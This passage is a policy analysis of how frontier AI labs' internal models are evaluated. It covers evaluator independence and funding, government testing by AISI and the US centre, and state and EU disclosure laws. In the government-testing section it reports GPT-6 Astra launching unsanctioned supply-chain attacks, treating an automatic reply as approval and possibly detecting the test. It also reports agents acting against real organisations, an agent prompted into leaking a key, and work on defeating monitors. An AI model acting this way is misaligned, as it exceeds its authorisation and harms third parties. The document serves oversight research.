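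Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a December 2025 partnership, so it could lose more than an evaluation contract by offending Anthropic. This doesn't show that its evaluators would soften a finding. The signatories also had an interest, since a ban on other business would favour small specialists over a large consulting firm. They included the head of Transluce and staff of METR and SecureBio.

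Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI, has ties to both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and may still hold a stake. OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire reportedly declined. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the AEF-1 standard would require Goodfire to disclose a stake like Anthropic's but would not forbid it. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

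AEF-1 also misses some conflicts of interest among individual evaluators. Its question about evaluation staff covers only those who "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor, which leaves out people who have just left, have finished a consulting job or are waiting for an offer. In METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No". Bak-Coleman's source for this is METR's own disclosures, which went further than the question required. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Evaluators could easily adopt that rule for disclosure, but banning anyone with such an interest in that period would exclude many of the people who know how a frontier developer works.

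### Who pays?

Evaluators fund their work in different ways. The table draws on METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), SecureBio's published principles, FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* and a 2026 CNBC report. FAR.AI is a research organisation that does some work for AI developers.

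| Evaluator | Source of money | Rules on independence |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; developers supply access and computing credits | Accepts no payment for its risk assessments |
| Apollo Research | Developers, generally at market rates | No pay that depends on results; no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates; staff with a financial interest step aside |
| SecureBio | Developers cover costs in some engagements and pay nothing in others | Discloses which applies; no pay that depends on results |
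| FAR.AI | At most 10% of revenue from for-profit AI developers | Keeps the right to publish what isn't confidential; has turned down contracts that restricted its rights |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic, directly | — |

METR is funded by donations, so a developer that dislikes one of its reports can't apply the most obvious pressure, which is to cut its budget. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. A developer can still stop supplying credits for using its models. These are valuable, and a thief who stole one of METR's access keys used about $600,000 worth in three weeks.

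Evaluators' donors may have an interest in the results. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities behind many evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes. Leicht's concern in *The AI Eval Political Economy* is that evaluators overlap heavily with the AI safety movement and its funders. A sceptic might expect those funders to reward alarming results, whereas a donor with shares in AI companies might prefer reassuring ones. METR has published findings that were unwelcome to both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is some evidence against a bias towards reassuring results but not against a bias towards alarming ones.

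Apollo argues that evaluators should charge a fair price, as in an established industry, which lets the field grow without patrons. But a rule against pay that depends on results protects only the current fee, not future work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor also has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" FAR.AI addresses this risk more directly by capping its income from AI developers at a tenth of its revenue, so that is the most it would lose if they all stopped hiring it. Such a cap also limits how much work an evaluator can do for developers unless its other income grows.

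### Access and the final text

However it is funded, an evaluator needs to be invited back, which can give a developer influence over its reports without any threat. METR and Redwood Research described this effect in their report on the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reports that they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments. They said that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access it eventually gave them. But they also said that when drafting, editing and redacting the report, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from calling in evaluators after serious incidents.

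Companies also negotiate what evaluators may publish. In September, Amodei promised publication "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

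Anthropic therefore concedes part of the accusation, because a right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control. It is also odd to apply this right to new firms, since readers have most reason to question the independence of an unfamiliar evaluator's first report. OpenAI's answer depends on how it defines "confidential". A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that crucial trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, the details of a training reward might be valuable to competitors and also explain why a model deceives people.

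Some arrangements fall in between. METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. The open letter proposes stricter limits on companies than any of these agreements. It would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

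Evaluators have not always been able to insist on such terms. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted a pilot in which it can't publish results about internal-only models.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the case. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents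 think.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

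OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said all three had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also referred to a "significant breach of trust" that the three had not mentioned in their public letter, but wouldn't describe it because it generally keeps personnel matters private. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It agreed with the letter's main requests, which were to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models and support open discussion with outside researchers.

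Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the researchers can't rebut an unspecified accusation if they don't know what it is. But OpenAI said the misconduct went *beyond* work with an evaluator, which implies that this work was part of its case. Other employees therefore have reason to be careful whichever side is right. In a post that CNBC quoted, Balesni said former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

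The three also asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The Apollo agreement's list of approved staff partly does this, because those listed at least know they have permission.

The law protects employees better when they go to officials than when they talk to an evaluator. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids retaliation against employees responsible for handling critical safety risks when they have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects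 people from liability for confidentially revealing a trade secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep their jobs.

An engineer who tells METR about a weak monitor would therefore depend largely on the employer's policies for protection. The open letter's signatories want candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but they demand protection against retaliation only for the evaluators.

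### Leaks, rivals and hackers

Developers have serious reasons to keep some control. Evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Hackers could also steal from them, because evaluators hold material that hackers want and have far smaller security budgets than the companies they examine.

METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that support this concern. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the AI-written app silently disabled its login page. An attacker found the server, prompted an agent to reveal its key to METR's account for public models, and spent $600,000 in credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and produce many odd errors. The developer had also supplied the credits for free, so METR had no bill or spending limit to alert it.

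The May incident came closer to exposing developers' secrets. After a tip-off, METR found hackers probing its systems and trying to trick its staff into giving up their passwords, possibly to reach frontier models. METR had also accidentally exposed a way to query a database that mistakenly held some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had probed the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or took private data. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems and hired a security lead.

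METR believes neither attack exposed sensitive information, but it calls both near-misses, and it was partly lucky in May. The incidents are a good argument against letting sensitive data leave a developer's premises, but a weaker one against embedded evaluation, where the data can stay on company devices, as it did in OpenAI's summer trial.

Companies have also discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work as a precaution, according to Reuters. This might catch someone copying code, but it would also discourage staff from speaking frankly and show the company what the evaluators were looking for. Bucknall and colleagues argue that it is hard to trust evaluators' independence or results if they lack privacy from the developer.

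The other precaution is to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A large organisation could comply with a rule on individuals by assigning separate teams. Extending the rule to whole organisations would make each more dependent on a single developer, and nobody could repeat METR's assessment of four companies at once. Limits on individuals, with barriers between teams, would address much of the same risk with fewer drawbacks.

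### Which remedies have been tried?

Under pooled funding, companies would pay into a common fund and someone else would distribute the money, so an evaluator wouldn't lose its fee for writing a critical report. Anthropic says funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, but it pays Accenture directly for now because it considers the work urgent. If the pool were voluntary, a company could still leave after a bad report or refuse access to an evaluator it disliked.

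Random or government assignment would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI used either method for its embedded evaluators, but random assignment has been tested in pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

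The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. It also relied on being able to remeasure a chimney's emissions, and there is no comparably simple way to check whether a model is scheming. Evaluators are also scarce. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and an expert in biology can't replace one in interpretability. Some states have begun to adopt proposals for government-licensed verifiers. Licensing would set a minimum standard but wouldn't by itself stop a developer from choosing among the verifiers who meet it.

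OpenAI has released excerpts from its testing agreements, and Apollo and Transluce have described their main terms. Critics learned of the restrictions from these disclosures. Publishing bad terms doesn't improve them, but it lets readers know to trust a report less. Full contracts would be more useful than summaries. Reuters, for example, had to rely on a contract it had seen privately to report that some evaluators need the developer's consent to publish confidential information.

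Some evaluators already limit their other business with the companies they evaluate. Apollo, for example, refuses grants and investments from them. Developers have not accepted a general ban on such business, and Accenture's appointment would probably breach one. A strict ban would exclude some of the few firms large enough to staff permanent teams at several developers. A narrower rule could forbid other business with the developer under evaluation but let a consulting firm assess that developer's competitors if it disclosed its work for those competitors.

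## What can government testing before release show about internal models?

Government institutes don't rely on developers' fees, so they avoid one of the conflicts of interest that private evaluators face, but they still depend on developers for access. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026 the US centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

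### What developers have agreed to

The first US agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements made no provision for telling the public about the tests.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the current administration's priorities. CAISI can test models before release and assess them afterwards, and developers frequently supply versions with few or no safeguards. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Experts from other agencies may take part, and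 the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The public now sees little of this work. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says the centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

In June President Trump created a second route, through the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs them to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release such a model to "other trusted partners". The order may not be read as creating a compulsory licence.

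The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework for these reviews. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished in September.

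Under the published US terms, a developer may refuse government testing. TechTarget, a technology news site, questioned whether refusal is realistic for companies that want federal contracts. Wanting those contracts may lead companies to submit models for testing, but they have no clear rules to rely on.

The UK's arrangements are also voluntary. AISI lists collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. In 2024 it agreed with its US counterpart to share access to models, and the two jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. AISI publishes many of its results, so most of what the public knows about government testing comes from Britain.

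### What the tests have found

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the network was small and had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

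AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two checkpoints were equally capable and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded overall, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. A second simulation gives better evidence, since the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the first never did. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that capability can jump without a new release. A single test of an internal model therefore soon goes out of date, because staff may be working with a later checkpoint than the one officials tested.

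In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models completed nearly all of them, so the tests could no longer measure how far above the trend they were.

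AISI built a harder network, called Zero Energy, with endpoint protection and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on this network with their cyber safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. No security staff were watching for the attack, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

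Those tests measured what models can do when told to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test, run before the model's public release, of whether Astra would attack without being told to. The institute told Astra only to complete a security exercise, and other language models simulated everything it touched. Astra sometimes went outside the exercise and attacked software that other people's systems depend on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was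 probably automatic.

In AISI's view, the main limitation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI had also switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. The 29.2% figure is therefore not a forecast of what customers would experience. It may be more informative about internal use, where a developer's staff sometimes run models with fewer safeguards.

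OpenAI's system card for Astra had been more favourable, describing the model as better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be correct, because OpenAI's evidence included simulations based on its own staff's coding work, while AISI's came from hacking exercises. But someone who read only the system card would have expected Astra to do better than Sol in AISI's test, and it did much worse.

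### What governments can add

Officials know things about attackers that private evaluators don't. For example, an intelligence agency that has studied how foreign hackers break into power stations can test whether a model could reproduce those methods, without making them public. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped AISI check the design of Zero Energy. But outsiders can't check a classified test. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the US standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch an error. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and take no money from developers, assess the evaluations, while officials keep the final decision.

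A government institute can also give the same test to several developers' models and name them, which METR avoided in its four-company pilot. AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. The match mattered because Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview as unusually dangerous, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Epoch AI notes that sceptics doubted the alarm about Mythos Preview because the two models scored similarly on several cyber benchmarks and GPT-5.5 had launched without a catastrophe. AISI's later results weaken the sceptics' case, since the newer Mythos checkpoint did better than GPT-5.5 on the same attack.

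Besides testing models, AISI has a team that tries to defeat the monitors frontier companies use internally, which gives officials some view of safeguards that customers never see.

Officials can also act on what they learn. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the cyber security centre told British organisations to reconsider their risk assessments. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, added that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. In the United States, the June order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

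The US government has also gone beyond advice by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5. But such an order stops customers from using a model, so it would not affect a model without customers unless officials could also restrict use by the developer's own staff.

### What happens if there is no release?

The June order counts its 30 days of government access back from a planned release to trusted partners. This is better than counting from a public launch because it would cover a limited programme such as Project Glasswing, but access could still come too late for internal use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, and the company announced it on 7 April. If the framework had existed and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, officials would have had access from 8 March, 12 days after staff did.

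An unsigned draft of the order had proposed 90 days, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. For Mythos Preview, that period would have begun on 7 January, before staff had the model. Either officials would have started with an unfinished checkpoint, or Anthropic would have had to postpone its partners' access. A longer review could therefore lengthen the time a model is used only inside its developer.

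The order's timeline never starts for a model that nobody plans to release. The order does let a developer ask whether a model under development is covered, and NIST's tests show that officials can examine some unreleased models by agreement. But NIST didn't identify those models, so outsiders can't tell whether they were meant only for internal use or were awaiting release. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra only after the developers had announced the models. If a developer never announces a model, the public may not learn that it was tested.

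In an August 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog, *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that other approaches seem significantly better than tying requirements to releases, though system cards are an established practice. The worry is that such requirements can encourage developers to keep models internal for longer. Suppose releasing a model requires six weeks of testing and reports, while using it internally requires none. Delaying release lets the developer postpone that work while its staff keep benefiting from the model. During the delay, outsiders lose both the tests and the ordinary scrutiny of a released product.

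The strength of this incentive depends on what the developer gives up by waiting. For a company that needs revenue and has close rivals, six weeks of work is minor compared with months of lost sales. That changes if a model becomes more valuable as an AI researcher than as a product, as Stix and colleagues expected. Mythos Preview is not a clear example, because Anthropic withheld it over concerns about misuse and still showed it to AISI. A release requirement therefore probably has little effect on ordinary product launches and more effect on the models that outsiders most need to know about.

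### Other ways to trigger a test

A government could test models at other points than release, mainly at a given stage of training, at a given level of capability, when internal use starts or on a fixed schedule.

| Trigger | When a test would happen | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | When a training run passes a set amount of computing or a set milestone | Comes before internal use and is fairly easy to measure | Computing is a rough guide to ability, and a later checkpoint may be much stronger |
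| Capability | When a model beats earlier models or crosses a danger threshold | Concentrates effort on the riskiest models | Somebody must already have tested the model well enough to notice |
| Internal use | Before many of the developer's teams can use the model | Matches the point at which many of the risks begin | A developer could widen access gradually and argue about when use became broad |
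| Calendar | Every few months, on the strongest models then in use | Postponing a release doesn't postpone the test | A new model may be in use for most of the interval before anyone tests it |

Developers already apply some rules of this kind to themselves. OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before deployment once a model reaches the Critical level for cyber capability, and it concluded that Astra had reached that level. In October, three US agencies also issued voluntary advice on handling incidents to organisations that train or evaluate non-public systems, as The Vanguard USA reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

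A capability trigger leaves the decision to test with whoever measures capability, though it sounds the most sensible option. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research suggests that a developer could honestly conclude that no government test was due while an outside evaluator doubted it. Testing on a fixed schedule requires less judgement, but models may have to wait for a test. If tests took place every three months, a model that entered use on a random day would wait about six weeks on average. The length of hacking task that models can complete grows by about 56% in three months, at the rate of progress AISI estimated in February.

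The calendar and internal-use triggers would work best together. Officials would test the strongest internal models every quarter, and also test any new model before the developer opened it to many teams. The first test should not be the only one, since Anthropic's early review of Mythos Preview missed its most concerning behaviour. Developers would object to the extra tests and delay, but a short check before broad use, with a fuller test at the next quarterly date, would keep the delay small.

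Any trigger also requires the government to know that the model exists. Under voluntary agreements, the developer decides whether to tell the government. But European Union law gives regulators some power to evaluate models, and several proposals in Congress would make some testing compulsory.

### Do governments have the staff, and would they want the models for themselves?

The state of the US centre partly supports the first objection. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, while the sums that Anthropic and Accenture have each planned for embedded evaluation come to at least $200 million a year on average. According to Associated Press, the government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since been acting director.

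Part of this gap is a political choice, as Britain's larger budget shows. OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money. Outside help can also let a small staff do more. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre and kept private so that models can't learn the answers in advance. But it is harder to hire people to test an agent for weeks than to buy a benchmark, and quarterly tests of every developer would need many more testers.

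Government testing of unreleased models needs secure facilities as well as skilled staff, because even skilled testers can make mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute found that in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own hacking exercises, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. The Congressional Research Service says that a government store of sensitive model details would itself attract hackers.

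The second objection is about motive, and more money wouldn't remove it. Three days after signing the June order, President Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to agency staff. The NSA would therefore help assess models it also wants to use. An agency that learned of an unreleased model with exceptional hacking ability might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. Political pressure could also distort results. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, and critics feared it could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others hoped the arrangement would bring the centre more attention and funding.

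These are good reasons to separate the testers from the agencies that would use the models. AISI, which sits in a science department, is a partial example, and Liu's independent assessors would provide another check. The case against having any government testing is weaker, because an agency that wants a powerful model can ask the developer for it anyway. Without a separate testing body, the only officials who knew about the model might be the ones hoping to use it. A government could also secretly build such models itself, and a testing institute with no authority over the security agencies could do little about that.

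## What must developers disclose about internal models, and what should they?

Officials can't test a model they don't know exists. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to report on the risks of using models internally, even if they never release them. European Union rules probably cover internal use too, though less explicitly.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is already in force. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

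The table compares these laws with the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice. The California column is based on the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, and the New York column on the New York State Senate's published text of the amending bill.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
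| Is internal use covered? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Probably, for models with systemic risk |
| What triggers the duty? | Being a large frontier developer, with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Placing a model on the market, which may include building it into a system for the developer's own use |
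| What must the developer report? | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | A safety framework, and a Model Report on the model's uses, risks and security |
| To whom? | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| How often? | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts | When the model goes on the market, and again after material changes |
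| What becomes public? | The developer's general framework, but not the summaries | The same | Shortened versions of the framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

### What the two states receive

Both state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, not counting access for evaluators. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model used only internally, even if outsiders have tested it. For such models, the public gets only the developer's framework, a general account of how the company handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the developer must follow it. But it describes procedures and doesn't have to mention any particular model.

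Officials receive more, but how much more depends on what "any assessment" means. Neither law lists what an assessment must contain, and the duty to send summaries doesn't clearly require a new assessment each quarter. A developer whose framework promises one thorough assessment a year could argue that it has little to summarize in the other three quarters.

The definition of catastrophic risk further limits what the summaries must cover. It includes only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A company whose model doubled the speed of its research would have to mention this only if its assessment linked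 the change to such a catastrophe.

New York's officials have somewhat more power over the summaries than California's. A California developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule and need only inform the state, while a New York developer needs the office's agreement. Kwon and Casper write that both states may pass developers' reports to other agencies, but California's provision names only reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees, while New York's expressly includes the summaries of internal risk.

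Both states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. From 2028, New York's office must also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report. The report may include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it doesn't compromise trade secrets or security, so legislators could learn something general about internal use. California's emergency office must also produce an annual report, but it covers only incidents.

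### Is an internal-only model on the European market?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, treats a model as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most internal models in operational use, because a developer has to connect a model to tools and company systems before the model can do much work.

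The same recital has an exception for models used purely for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, should always be subject to the relevant duties, so the exception gives frontier developers little help. A developer could still argue that a model without customers was never on the market, because a recital guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own.

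The answer decides whether the AI Office gets a Model Report. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, a company that has signed the Code must describe how it has used and expects to use the model, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must also justify accepting the remaining risks and describe its security. These requirements are much more specific than anything in the state laws.

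Kwon and Casper say that for internal-only models the AI Office would mainly receive the high-level safety framework, because Model Reports are due when a model goes on the market. This seems to conflict with their reading of Recital 97, under which building the model into an internal system already counts as placing it on the market. Until a regulator or court settles the point, developers have a reason to prefer the narrower interpretation, under which such internal use doesn't count.

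### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper identify three recurring weaknesses in these laws. The first is unclear scope. California and New York require developers to explain in their frameworks how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. Suppose 20 engineers try a new coding model in March, 200 use it in April, and by May the company relies on it to maintain its training software. The developer could say that extensive use began in March, April or May.

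One remedy is to base developers' duties on what a model does, such as whether staff rely on its work or whether it can reach sensitive systems, but officials would depend on the company for those facts. Duties could instead apply once the total computing a model uses while running passes a threshold. That total would be easier to measure, but a harmless model with many users might reach the threshold before a dangerous model with few.

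The second weakness is that compliance with the laws is judged at particular moments, while internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a developer assesses in January, then keeps training and connecting to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although the company considered each change too small to report. Suppose the company reports a change only if it increases the length of coding tasks the model can finish by more than 2%. A 2% increase every working day for eight weeks would multiply that length by 1.02⁴⁰, or about 2.2, without triggering a report. The EU code requires updates after material changes, including access to new tools, but the developer still decides which changes are material.

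The third is that officials know less than the company and may not know what to ask about. In New York, for example, a large developer must file a disclosure statement giving its name, addresses, owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. The state will therefore know which companies to regulate, whereas California has no such register. But the statement doesn't have to list the models those companies use internally. Officials might learn of one from the quarterly summary, though they would receive the company's conclusions without the evaluation data behind them.

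### What Charnock and colleagues would have developers disclose

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) try to fill in the detail that the laws leave out. (This is a separate paper from the one on levels of access for evaluators.) They cover any model that does privileged work inside a developer, such as AI research or producing training data, even if the public can also use it. Including released models is sensible because they may have permissions inside the company that no customer could give them.

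They divide the information into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research and coding benchmarks; differences from public models; share of internal computing that privileged models use | Earlier warning of jumps in ability, and a view of the pace of progress | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to speed up | Publish after a delay or in normalized form |
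| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to training systems that experts review | Shows where errors or sabotage could do the most damage | Reveals valuable working methods and may attract criticism | Publish a general account and give details to regulators or trusted evaluators |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, and results of misalignment tests | Gives evidence that safeguards work and lets experts find faults | Helps attackers, or the model itself, avoid detection | Keep the details of safeguards confidential |
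| Governance | Forbidden uses, staff access, and planned responses to worrying behaviour | Shows who controls the model and whether the company has prepared for trouble | Exposes weak practices and lets companies excuse them by pointing to worse rivals | Allow confidential outside reviews |

They pick four priorities, since a company might not answer everything: the worrying behaviours the company monitors and its planned responses, how its internal models differ from its public ones, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training systems that human experts review. The last is the most useful for tracking change over time, because a company could report it as a number every quarter. That number needs a description of the review method, since a reviewer may spend an hour on a change or only glance at it.

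Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments are active and how long each has lasted, but gave these questions lower priority. That seems a mistake for reports to regulators. A list of models and start dates would reveal few technical secrets, and officials could use it to see which models to ask about.

They would have developers report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a section in a model's system card, because a system card appears only with a new model and may leave out internal work unrelated to that model.

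### A safety case every quarter

Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose that developers also argue that internal use is acceptably safe. The central document would be a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. It would address both models that misbehave on their own initiative and insiders who misuse or steal models. For each threat, the developer would discuss means, motive and opportunity, as METR did in its pilot.

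The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the means to do harm will weaken as models improve. The argument that it lacks the opportunity depends on safeguards, which someone needs to keep testing by attacking them. Maheshwari and colleagues expect arguments about motive to become the most important in the long run, because a very capable model with wide access could do harm if it had a motive to. Motive is also the hardest of the three to measure, so they want evidence on all of them.

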